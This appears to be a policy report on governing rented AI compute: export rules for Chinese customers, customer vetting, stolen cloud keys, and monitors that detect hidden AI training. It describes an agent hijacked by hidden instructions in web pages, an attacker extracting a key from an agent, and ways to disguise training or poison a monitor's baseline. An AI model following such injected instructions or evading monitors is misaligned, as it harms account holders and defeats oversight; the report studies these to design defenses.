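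Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows US export rules and that Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says it has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the census finds every chip where it should be, that would largely answer the charge of diversion, but it might not show who has been using the chips.

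Other investigations in the region also concern hardware. Singapore began one in 2025 after an anonymous tip about servers from the American companies Dell and Supermicro, which had gone on to Malaysia and perhaps further, according to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia may have been bound* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that prosecutors have since charged a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers. Investigators in such cases can trace the servers and their customs declarations, but a rental leaves contracts and login records, which are mostly held by the companies under suspicion.

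### Which rentals were lawful

Before 19 November 2026, no general US rule required a license just because a Chinese company was using advanced chips in a third country. An earlier rental was probably lawful if the data center had obtained its chips legally, the customer was not on a blacklist and the provider did not know of a forbidden purpose such as weapons work. By that test, Apex's 2024 and 2025 agreements would have been lawful as rentals, unless the chips had arrived illegally. Commerce may disagree. The November rule came with statements about the legal status of earlier deployments, and Morrison Foerster calls those statements significant but contestable.

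The rule affects existing agreements. It applies to computing that a data center provides "to or for" companies with headquarters in China, so it can cover an agreement even if a Singaporean subsidiary signed it. Apex's supplement alone would exceed the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. Even if its 44,820 petaflops refer to 4-bit arithmetic, they come to about 179,000,000 TPP, or 15 times the threshold. For 16-bit arithmetic, the figure is 60 times the threshold. A data center could have properly accepted Apex as a customer in March 2025 and still need a license to continue serving it on the same machines in February 2027.

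Sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad differ because the subsidiary owns the chips. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) traces the opening for such sales to May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The department closed it on 31 May 2026 with guidance that these sales need a license, but it let companies keep using chips they had already bought. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from a Washington think tank, treats the guidance as a sign that American firms had been selling illicitly. Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (2026) describes a potential loophole, which would mean that the sellers took advantage of the rules without necessarily breaking them. Even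 if nobody hid anything, a supplier could know exactly who owned its customer and still be unsure whether it was allowed to sell.

### The identity checks proposed in 2024

The Commerce Department had proposed identity checks for cloud customers almost three years before the November rule. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (29 January 2024), mainly concerned foreign hackers, who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not track their customers' identities, so investigators who demand a customer's name may not get it.

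American IaaS providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, both when a customer opened an account and while the customer kept it. This would have been a change, since companies had told the department that providers collected no uniform set of facts about new customers, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment.

Providers would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers verified identities in the same way, and report any transaction they knew of that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The Secretary of Commerce would have decided which models counted and updated the definition as the technology changed. Foreign resellers would have had to send their American suppliers the same kind of report, and suppliers would have had to cut off any reseller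 that did not. In a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), the Commerce Department imposed a similar duty on recipients of certain chips exported to China, who must screen remote users.

The 2024 proposal included something like a trusted-trader program. A provider that showed it followed good security practices to deter abuse could ask to exempt itself, a type of account or a reseller from the identity checks. Some commenters objected that exemptions would defeat the purpose.

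Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the training reports and the reseller checks. The identity checks for direct customers are based on a January 2021 order, so the department could probably still finalize those checks.

The proposal would have done the most about resellers, since it required someone to check the reseller's customers. But it defined a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an account at an American provider. If such a reseller supplied a second reseller, the second would have counted as a customer, and the proposal, as worded, would not have required it to check its own customers.

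The proposal would have done little about the laboratory. A provider would learn the name of a foreign university and perhaps of the people who run it, but not of the student at the keyboard. For a subsidiary, the search for a beneficial owner could miss the parent. A large listed company may have no individual shareholder with the required 25 percent, and the person who exercises substantial control over the subsidiary may be a local director, so a provider that followed every step could still record a Singaporean name. Even if the provider did identify a Chinese parent, that alone would not have been a reason to refuse the customer, because the proposal was mainly about recording and reporting.

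These checks would probably catch a careless front company, but somebody who finds a willing citizen to own the shares and sign the forms can present a real passport and a real company. Several commenters warned that malicious actors knew how to get around identity verification altogether. The checks still have some value, because they leave a signed statement that investigators can later test, and they make fronts slower and more expensive to set up.

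The proposal would probably have missed Megaspeed, the largest known case of Chinese demand for chips in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed was not an American provider, and in the deals that Reuters described, it was buying servers that it would run itself rather than reselling an American company's service.

### Forwarders and consolidators

Cargo has middlemen too. A freight forwarder arranges transport for its clients, and a consolidator packs several clients' goods into one container. The shipping line may deal only with the consolidator, much as a compute provider may deal only with a reseller. Customs agencies handle these arrangements fairly well by passing responsibility from one company to the next. In US air cargo, for instance, the forwarder can vet its own client as a known shipper.

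This works partly because a carton is in only one place at a time. A company receiving 30 cartons can count them, look for damage and check the seal number before signing. If it finds 29, it refuses to sign for 30. Once it has signed, it has the goods and the previous holder does not, so the paperwork matches who physically controls them.

Unlike someone who hands over a shipped good, a customer that shares an access key with a colleague still has the key, and a hundred people can use it at once. A reseller of computing never holds the machines. It knows its customers' names and what they paid, while the provider can see which chips are in use and how heavily. Neither has enough information to answer for the whole job, so a rule that makes the reseller responsible may cover activity the reseller can't see.

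Evidence of misuse also lasts longer in a shipped box than on a shared chip. Suppose a consolidator packs goods for 30 clients and an officer finds illegal pills in carton 17. The label and the consolidator's receipt identify the client it came from. Now suppose a reseller has 30 customers sharing 1,000 chips, and one of them runs a forbidden job between two and five in the morning. By six, the same chips hold another customer's data. An investigator can find the right customer if the reseller kept a log. Otherwise, the provider's records identify only the reseller's account.

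A provider could deal with much of this by requiring a separate sub-account for each of a reseller's customers. It would then see each customer's use directly, whereas a shipping line would have to unpack the container to see each customer's goods. Resellers have a reason to resist, since the provider often competes with them and would get a list of their customers. Even with sub-accounts, the provider would know only the names the reseller chose to enter.

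### Software agents

Software agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it harder to say who the end user is. Suppose a drug company gives an agent a credential and a budget and tells it to improve a protein model. Overnight the agent rents 200 extra chips, starts 40 training jobs and abandons 31 of them. Nobody broke a rule, but the provider vetted the company, and no employee chose any of the jobs the agent ran.

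The simplest answer is to treat the agent as the company's tool and hold the company responsible for it, as it would be for an employee. That seems right when the company gave the instructions. Giving each agent its own credential, linked to a named responsible person, would also help, for the same reason separate logins help in a laboratory.

The trusted-shipper analogy works less well when someone other than the account holder gives the instructions. A software company might sell subscriptions to an agent that rents chips on the company's account whenever a subscriber's request needs them. The subscriber has no contract with the compute provider and may not know there is one. In practice the software company is reselling computing, but it would describe its product as software. Some of the companies that advised the Commerce Department before the 2024 proposal wanted a narrow definition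 that would leave out firms selling software over the internet. That made sense when those firms sold payroll or email, but an agent that writes and runs whatever code a subscriber asks for gives the subscriber much of what a rented machine would.

An outsider may not even need a subscription. Agents read web pages, emails and documents as they work, and an outsider can hide instructions in that material. If the drug company's agent follows them, it will run the outsider's job with a valid credential, from the usual place and within its budget. The company agreed to let the agent use its account but did not agree to run jobs for outsiders.

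## Stolen credentials

Someone who steals a customer's credential needs neither the customer's permission nor a front company. To the provider, the request appears to come from an organization it has already approved. More thorough vetting would not help, because the provider judged the organization correctly.

### Proofing, authentication and authorization

People often talk about "checking who someone is" as if it were one task, but security engineers divide access control into three.

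Identity proofing establishes who an applicant is. Under the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the applicant gives evidence to the body that issues credentials. That body can then vouch for the applicant at one of three levels of assurance. The guidelines are for individuals who use government systems, but a compute provider does something similar when it reads a company's registration papers and looks up its owners.

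Authentication checks whether a request comes from the party that went through proofing. It happens when a person logs in or a program presents a key. But a key only shows that the sender has the key.

Authorization determines what the request may do. A drug company's key might allow its holder to rent 200 chips but not 2,000, or to read one set of files but not another.

NIST sets separate requirements for identity proofing and authentication, and an organization can do one well and the other badly. For example, a bank that carefully checks a customer's passport but then accepts "1234" as a password has strong proofing and weak authentication.

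Trusted-shipper vetting is mostly identity proofing. CTPAT's criteria cover badges and computer security, so a validation team learns something about how carefully a member protects its credentials, but it can't tell who will use them later. This matters less in cargo, because a person has to hand over the goods and an officer can open the box. A compute provider has no physical handover and must do all its authentication and authorization in software.

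Identity proofing can also fail at the customer instead of the provider. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, traces 6 percent of the intrusions the firm investigated in 2025 to insiders, most of them North Korean IT workers. These workers use stolen identities to get hired, and the employer then gives them genuine credentials. A compute provider could vet the employer and authenticate the worker without error and still be providing compute to North Korea.

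### How keys leak and who buys them

Many cloud credentials are short strings of text, and people copy them into places they shouldn't. An employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left a key in code posted publicly on GitHub for two months. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that anyone who found the key could have queried private models that xAI seemed to have made for working with internal data from SpaceX and Tesla.

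Keys also leak through suppliers. The consultancy KPMG describes an attack on LiteLLM, a free tool that forwards requests to AI services and has more than 95 million downloads a month. The attackers' version of the tool stored every key that passed through it. Other thieves infect laptops with software that collects saved passwords, or call a company's help desk, posing as employees, and ask for a password reset.

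A key can keep working long after it leaks. In late 2025 an intruder entered one company's systems with Amazon cloud keys that had probably leaked in 2022, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026). A company that renewed its trusted status every three years could have passed a review between the leak and the intrusion.

Thieves often sell credentials instead of using them. Brokers package stolen logins for ransomware gangs, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). A similar trade now exists for AI, usually called LLMjacking after the large language models behind chatbots. In January 2025 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which it accused of running such a trade with stolen keys.

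The trade has grown since then. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, draws on break-ins at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Some sellers pool stolen keys behind a gateway and charge customers for access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one such service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a victim's account ran up almost $1 million in charges. The subscribers may not know whose account they are using, and the provider sees only the victim's name.

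Nearly all the public cases concern access to finished models. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that thieves also use stolen accounts to rent GPUs, the chips that run AI models, but the coverage gives no figures for GPU rental. The method is much the same, since one cloud credential can often give access to both models and GPUs.

### How many break-ins start with a credential

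Published estimates of the share of break-ins that involve a credential problem range from 9 to 83 percent, depending on which break-ins are counted and how a credential problem is defined. Verizon's annual breach report, which Security Point Break (2026) summarizes, is at the lower end.

| Dataset | What it covers | Share that began with credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, all cases | Targeted attacks that the firm investigated in 2025 | 9% stolen credentials |
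| Verizon, via Security Point Break | More than 22,000 confirmed breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | 13% credential abuse |
| Mandiant, cloud cases | Those 2025 attacks that reached a victim's cloud systems | 16% stolen credentials |
| Google Cloud, own platform | A subset of incidents on Google Cloud, second half of 2025 | 27% weak or missing credentials |
| Google Cloud, Mandiant's cases | Attacks on major cloud and online software services, second half of 2025 | 21% stolen credentials, 83% any identity problem |

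The 16 and 83 percent figures differ mostly because they use different definitions. Mandiant's 16 percent for cloud cases counts only credentials that the attacker already had. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving access, accounts for another 23 percent, break-ins through a supplier for 17, email phishing for 15 and insiders for 14. Together with the stolen credentials, these come to 85 percent. In nearly all such cases the intruder gets access that looks legitimate, so the higher figure is probably more useful to a compute provider.

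The narrow figures have been falling. Mandiant's figure for all cases was 16 percent in 2024. On Google's platform, weak or missing credentials fell from 47 percent of incidents to 27 percent during 2025, while flaws in customers' software rose from 3 percent to 45 percent. Google thinks its stronger default protections may be the reason, which is plausible, but Google is not a neutral judge. Verizon attributes part of the decline in its figure to a change in categories. A break-in that starts with a software flaw can also end with a stolen key, and these statistics would count it under software.

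All of these datasets leave out thefts that nobody noticed, and Mandiant's leave out victims who cleaned up without calling Mandiant. They also contain little information about stolen computing. In the cloud cases from the second half of 2025, 73 percent of the intruders were after data. None of the reports estimates how many chip-hours thieves use.

Victims often take weeks to notice an intruder. The median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). Espionage cases had a median of 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases, an outsider such as the police warned them in 34 percent, and the attackers announced themselves in 14 percent.

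Stolen computing should be discovered sooner, because the victim is billed for it. In one of Google's cases, a thief made over 500,000 requests to a model in less than eight hours, and some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day. But these thieves were reselling access and had no reason to avoid notice. A government that wanted a few hundred chips for several months would probably behave more like the spies.

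### A key stolen on a Friday night

Suppose a research institute studies antibiotic resistance. In January a compute provider checks the institute's registration, trustees, funding and publications, and approves it to rent up to 512 H100s at a time without further review. The next review is three years away. At nine on a Friday evening, a thief copies an access key from a researcher's badly configured website and starts using all 512 chips. Nobody at the institute looks at the account until nine on Monday morning.

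In those 60 hours the thief uses 30,720 chip-hours, worth about $154,000 at Heim and Egan's price of $5 each. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips perform about 4.4 × 10^22 operations, one seventy-fifth of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. The thief can't train a leading model over a weekend, but could run about 300 attacks like the earlier one on a hospital, which took 100 chips for an hour.

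Each of the provider's checks gave a correct result for what it tested. The institute exists and does what it says, the key is valid, and 512 chips is within the limit. The institute would also have passed its three-yearly review if the provider had carried it out that Friday afternoon.

Something close to this happened in March 2026 to METR, a research organization that tests what advanced AI models can do. METR would do well in customer vetting because it has security certification and AI companies trust it with unreleased models. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers put a tool for managing AI agents on a personal server that anyone could reach over the internet. The tool was supposed to require a Google login, but a bug silently turned that off. An attacker found the site, asked one of the agents for its key, and got it.

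The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits. METR routinely runs very large tests, so its staff were used to heavy use and odd error messages. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had exceeded the provider's rate limits. The model's developer had donated the credits, so METR had no bill to worry about, and that kind of key could not be given a spending limit at the time.

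Authorization did limit the damage. METR keeps its access to unreleased models, and to models without the usual safeguards, under separate keys that this researcher didn't have, so the thief got only the access that the public could already buy.

### Login and session defenses

Phishing-resistant login replaces the password with a secret that stays on a physical key or on the user's own device. When the user logs in, the site sends a challenge, and the device signs it only if the request comes from the site's genuine address. A fake login page therefore collects nothing that a thief can reuse. A thief may still persuade the help desk by phone to register a new device, so Google Cloud recommends a video call or a manager's approval before any reset. Google Cloud also reports that thieves collect the session cookies and long-lived tokens that a site issues after a successful login, which let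 the holder continue without logging in again. Phishing-resistant login would not have protected the institute, because its stolen key belonged to a program that never logs in the way a person does.

Programs need a different protection, such as a key bound to a device. The key sits in a secure chip inside one machine and signs each request there, and the provider rejects any request without a valid signature. This stops a thief who has only copied a credential from a website, but one who controls the machine can still have it sign any request. METR's attacker had also set up lasting access to the researcher's server, so binding the key to that server might only have inconvenienced them.

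Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen credential works. Instead of a permanent key, the program gets a token that expires after, say, an hour, and then has to request another. The Amazon keys from 2022 would have been worthless by 2025, and the institute's thief would have lost access by ten o'clock. There are two catches:

- The program needs some way to prove that it deserves the next token. If the thief has stolen that too, the tokens will keep coming.
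- A job that is already running on rented machines may carry on after the token that started it expires, unless the provider ties the two together.

An hour can also be a long time. The thief who made 500,000 requests in under eight hours averaged more than 62,500 an hour.

The provider can also re-evaluate access during a session by comparing current use with what it knows about the account, such as its usual devices, locations, services and amounts. If something looks wrong, it can ask for a fresh login, reduce the limit or stop the job. In several of Google's cases, the thieves switched on AI services that the victim had never used, which Google advises companies to treat as a critical incident. If an institute that normally rents 20 chips suddenly takes 512 on a Friday night, from a country where it has no staff, the change should be easy to spot. If the institute runs 500-chip jobs most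 weekends, the provider has little to go on except the location, which a thief can disguise.

A spending cap is cruder but doesn't require anyone to judge who is using the account. With a cap of $20,000 per weekend, the thief using the institute's credentials would have reached the limit at about five on Saturday morning. The institute's own researchers could also reach it if they ran a large job, so somebody would need to be available to raise the cap.

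Zero trust is the principle behind most of these measures. In guidance from 2020, NIST describes it as not trusting any user or device automatically just because of where it is on the network or who owns it. An organization decides on access separately for each session and resource, using current information about the user, the device and their behavior. Trusted-shipper programs start from nearly the opposite default. A provider could still combine the two by treating a customer's vetting as one input among several, as European customs officers do with AEO status.

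NIST wrote its guidance for organizations that protect their own systems, though, and they can usually inspect their employees' laptops. A compute provider mostly can't inspect its customers' laptops, so it has to rely on weaker signals or ask customers to install software. Even a provider with full information would struggle to detect the North Korean employee, who uses a company laptop, a real login and a job title that explains the work. It would also struggle to detect that the drug company's agent is following an outsider's hidden instructions.

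### A known shipper's stolen paperwork

A criminal could also steal the identity of a known shipper in US air cargo, for example by obtaining a furniture company's account number, letterhead and shipping forms. The criminal would still have to bring a package to a freight forwarder or wait somewhere for a driver to collect it. Staff would see the person's face and vehicle, cameras might record them, and a regular driver might notice that the pickup location had changed. The package would then have to pass the usual screening before it could fly on a passenger plane.

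Thieves do steal freight by posing as trucking companies. But they have to show up in person, and they can take only what fits in the truck. Stolen paperwork gets them only as far as the counter, where other checks begin. In the institute's case, a thief with the stolen key can use the machines from any country with no further checks, and the researchers may not notice the theft because their own copy of the key still works.

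### Whether approval makes an account a better target

A thief would presumably prefer a pre-approved account, because it has high limits and the provider asks few questions. No published data compare thefts from vetted and unvetted accounts, so this is an inference.

METR's experience gives some support to the idea that privileged access attracts hackers. In May 2026, two months after the first theft, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to the most advanced models, which an ordinary customer's account would not have offered. METR is only one organization, however, and it is unsure of the hackers' motive.

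On the other hand, many thieves don't seem to choose their targets. Techzine reports that researchers' decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions, about 972 a day, between December 2025 and January 2026. Part of that campaign was automated scanning for any exposed AI system, and a well-vetted organization may be less likely to leave one exposed.

Small accounts can be lucrative for thieves too. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that a team of three developers in Mexico normally paid $180 a month for Google's AI services. In February somebody apparently stole their key and ran up $82,000 in two days. That is about $41,000 a day, compared with roughly $29,000 a day at METR, where the thief took more in total because the theft lasted ten times as long.

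Approval could therefore easily make a theft last longer if the provider and the customer both expect heavy use and have agreed not to ask about it, though it may not make theft more likely or faster. Providers could test this by using their own fraud records to compare how long thefts go unnoticed in accounts with high and low limits. In the meantime, they could approve an institute for 512 chips but issue keys that work for only 20 until a named person asks for more.

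## Workloads that change after approval

A hypothetical forecasting company rents 1,024 H100 chips for two years. Its application says it will simulate the atmosphere, and for nine months it does. Then sales of its forecasts disappoint, and its engineers start training a large language model on the same chips. The customer, the contract, the credentials and the monthly bill stay the same. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips could perform the number of operations used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about 94 days. The company could therefore finish training a model of that size in the thirteenth month, almost a year before its next review.

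A company's application for compute access can be true when the company writes it and later stop describing what the chips are doing, even if nobody has stolen a key or set up a front. Customs agencies are less exposed to this problem because they get cargo data for every shipment. If an importer of office chairs switched to chemicals, it would have to change its paperwork with the first container. A compute provider that relies on one-time vetting asks what the customer plans to do only at the start.

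### Purpose, scale and method

A customer can change the purpose, scale or method of its computing. If the forecasting company goes from 100 chips to 1,000 for the same simulation, it has changed only the scale. If it replaces its physics equations with a neural network trained on past weather, it has changed only the method, although it is now training an AI model. If it later trains a language model instead, it has changed the purpose, but the chips are doing much the same kind of work.

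A customer should need fresh approval when a new purpose falls under a different rule or carries a different danger from the approved one. Switching from forecasting rain to forecasting wind wouldn't require it, but switching to training a language model on a thousand chips would. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of an AI model into design, training, enhancement (such as further training on a smaller dataset) and deployment. Approvals could use these stages as boundaries, so that a customer approved only to run a finished model would need new approval to train one.

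A metered ceiling like Egan and Heim's would be enough to handle changes in scale. The customer would need new approval once it reached a set number of chips or a set total of operations.

A change of method should normally need no approval, since engineers change their software every week. But the provider should at least hear about a change that defeats one of the other limits. For example, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can defeat a cap on the number of chips.

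The difficulty is that purpose matters most and is the hardest of the three to measure.

### What a provider can observe

Compute providers don't normally look at customers' code or data, but they collect a good deal of other information, which Heim and colleagues sort into five categories. The last column applies these categories to the forecasting company's switch from a physics simulation to a language model.

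| Category | Examples | What the switch would change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Names, billing address, internet addresses, login times | Nothing |
| Billing | Type of chip reserved, hours of use | Nothing |
| Cluster level | Power draw, traffic between servers | Probably the pattern over time |
| Node level (a single server) | How busy the processors and their memory are | Probably the pattern over time |
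| Workload level | Code, data, training settings | Nearly everything |

According to Heim and colleagues, customers can fake much of the customer information, but altering the billing records is very hard or impossible. Customers can change the cluster and node readings by rewriting their software, though the rewritten software will probably run more slowly. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024 and learned that providers often already collect such readings to improve their services.

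Billed chip-hours set an upper limit on the size of any job, and processor utilization readings can narrow that to a closer estimate of how much computing the customer actually did. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting.

Network traffic gives a rough idea of the type of work a computer is doing. In a large training run, the chips exchange data with one another in regular patterns but communicate little with the outside world. A model that serves the public receives questions and sends answers all day.

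The number of chips in use is a weaker sign of large AI training than it seems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that such training stands out because it uses thousands of chips for many days, but rates the feasibility of using this signal to verify treaties as low, because an operator can split a large job into smaller ones that look harmless. For the forecasting company, the signal fails even if the job isn't split, because the company's approved work also uses 1,024 chips for months.

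Heim and colleagues would combine these readings with declarations. A customer with enough chips for advanced training would state how it planned to use them, and might do so again for each large workload. The provider would check the statement automatically and follow up by hand if the result was uncertain. The declarations would restore something like the cargo data that customs gets with each container.

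### Telling training from other work

When many chips train a model together, they process a batch of data, calculate how to adjust the model's weights, exchange the results and start again, about once a second. Running a finished model doesn't require calculating adjustments, which takes about twice as much computing as processing the data, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it.

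Early classifiers, trained on records from an MIT computing cluster, distinguished AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that commercial providers could match this, because researchers had mostly run the sample workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

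*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* tested a much wider range. Its classifier uses nine routine readings, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, which Nvidia chips supply every second without slowing the job. The researchers ran 162 workloads 1,404 times on nine models of chip. The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate at separating training from everything else, and it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. On undisguised jobs, it also worked with chip models missing from its training data, achieving perfect scores on eight of the nine and over 99 percent on the other.

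The other work included scientific computing, such as Fourier transforms, which some weather models also use. The classifier would probably detect it if the forecasting company switched from simulating the atmosphere to training a language model. Detection would be less likely with electricity readings alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power monitoring by itself cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. The tests used at most eight chips at a time, so applying the results to a thousand chips is an extrapolation, although jobs on several chips were easier to recognize than jobs on one.

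Detection is less reliable when a customer disguises its training. The hardest cases came from evaders who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. When the current classifier's training data had no examples of such a disguise, it detected between 43 and 87 percent of the disguised training. After the researchers added examples, the classifier detected all of the disguised training.

All nine readings pass through software on the machine. A provider can generally trust them, because a customer who rents a server doesn't control the layer underneath. But the provider could forge them, which is a problem for a regulator who suspects the provider. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoid this problem with a probe clamped around a chip's power cables, which measures the current millions of times a second. They recorded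 930 five-second samples from one Nvidia H200, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models that weren't in its training data. The methods they tried for disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. But they tested only one chip, and a regulator would need physical access to the data center and probably a permanent presence there.

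### Checking work against its description

A provider could also ask the narrower question of whether the chips are still doing the work the customer declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with the same kind of probe, also on a single H200. The monitor learned the pattern of declared work from recordings of the current while a small language model answered queries and while the chip was idle. It raised an alarm whenever the current stopped resembling those recordings, so it needed no examples of forbidden work.

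Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training among the declared work, and the monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Of the methods here, this one is the most like the seal on a container. It has the same weakness: a smuggler can load contraband before the container is sealed. Kimpson found that if an operator secretly runs training while the inspector makes the first recordings, the monitor can classify training as normal and fail to flag it.

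Honest mistakes are easier to notice. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of the recordings, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. But such a monitor might also raise an alarm when a customer innocently changes its methods. It would work well for a hospital that runs the same scan-reading program for three years, but a drug company that tries forty new experiments a month would need new recordings for many of them, and somebody would have to check that each recording was clean.

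Meters that cover a whole building would be cheaper to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the once-a-second rhythm in simulated readings. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. They have not yet tested it on a real data center. Because the method detects the rhythm rather than the training itself, other repetitive work can also set it off, perhaps including a weather simulation that calculates one time step after another.

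Power readings are worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, so two very different jobs can draw the same power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do in the declared number format. An inspector with extra authority, such as the right to rerun the declared work, could reduce that to about 6 percent. A provider's own chip-hour records already limit the total, so this matters mainly to a regulator who doesn't trust those records.

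These methods reveal the type of work far better than its purpose. Suppose the forecasting company replaces its physics equations with a neural network. A training classifier should raise an alarm, even though the company is still forecasting the weather. If the company later switches to training a language model, the classifier will report training both before and after, so it gives no new warning of the change that should have required approval. Kimpson's monitor might detect that change because it reacts to any departure from the recordings, but the declared work in that experiment didn't include training, so nobody knows how well the monitor would distinguish one kind of training from another.

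### Recording traffic for a later audit

Somebody eventually has to look at the code or data to find out what a model is for, but a record that the operator can't alter could let an inspector wait until there is a reason to look. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world. It would calculate a hash of each piece of data that passes, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. Later, the inspector could pick a hash, demand the data behind it and have a secure facility check whether the declared work produces that output.

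The design would let inspectors check past work, as if customs could reopen a container months after delivery. Nobody has built it, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design would make it hard to send out the results of a forbidden job unnoticed, but it wouldn't directly stop the job from running. Repeating an AI computation exactly is also difficult.

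*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes similar devices inside the data center that would log random samples of the data entering and leaving the AI chips. Devices closer to the chips would reveal more, but attaching them to individual chips would be very difficult.

Both proposals are meant for agreements between countries. In an ordinary rental, most of the data would belong to customers, who would have to accept that somebody was storing it for inspectors.

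### Confidential computing

A customer such as the drug company with unpublished compounds may instead want a service in which even the provider's engineers cannot read its data. Confidential computing offers this by running the customer's software inside a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, using keys that the provider's software never holds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how Intel's and Nvidia's versions work together to protect a model's weights, the questions people send it and its answers, in memory and on the links between chips. Before sending anything, the customer can ask for an attestation, a signed report from the hardware about the software and settings it is running. The chip releases its keys only if the report passes verification.

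This protects a customer against outside attackers as well as a curious provider. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examine the version on Nvidia's H100 and note that its threat model includes an attacker who controls the provider's host machine. Such an attacker should get only encrypted data. They add that Nvidia has published few technical details, which makes the system hard for outsiders to assess.

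The same protection limits what a provider can inspect. Nvidia says the chip's performance counters are off when the mode is fully on, because an attacker could use them to infer what the customer is doing. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the mode doesn't guarantee an accurate account of the resources a job uses. The provider may also lose some of the nine routine readings, because the customer's encrypted machine controls the chip. It would still have the bill, the volume of outside traffic and the current in the power cables.

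The provider could also still switch the machines off, because the technology keeps data secret and intact but, as Gu and colleagues point out, doesn't guarantee that the service will stay available. However, the provider would lose some of the evidence it would use to decide when to do so.

Attestation might restore part of that evidence. The forecasting company could use it to prove that its machines were running the approved weather program, without revealing the data. Heim and colleagues hope that customers will eventually be able to prove facts like which dataset they trained on, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested this in commercial use. Attestation would work best for software that rarely changes. If the engineers release a new version every week, somebody has to examine each one. An attestation for a program that runs whatever code it receives also proves very little.

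### Random inspection

Customs agencies can accept opening few containers because repeat offenders risk inspection with every shipment. If inspectors open each container with probability p, the chance that they open at least one of n containers is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At an inspection rate of 3 percent, a smuggler who sends 20 containers has about a 46 percent chance of having at least one opened.

The formula assumes that every container holds contraband, that it stays there until the officer arrives, that the officer will recognize it, and that each inspection is an independent chance to catch the smuggler. Computing jobs can break all four assumptions.

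A customer can alter a workload between inspections. Suppose a provider checks an account at one random moment each day. If a forbidden job runs for three hours every night, each check has a one-in-eight chance of catching it, and the chance of catching it at least once in 20 days is 93 percent. The chance of catching a single one-hour attack is about 4 percent. Random checks can therefore work better than customs inspections against steady misuse, but they would rarely catch a brief attack.

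The provider could check more often, since reading a meter takes far less work than unloading a container. Kimpson's monitor works in five-second windows, or 17,280 a day. Cankaya and colleagues apply the customs formula to their stored hashes. They calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who misreported one record in a thousand, but no customs service could open that many containers from one importer.

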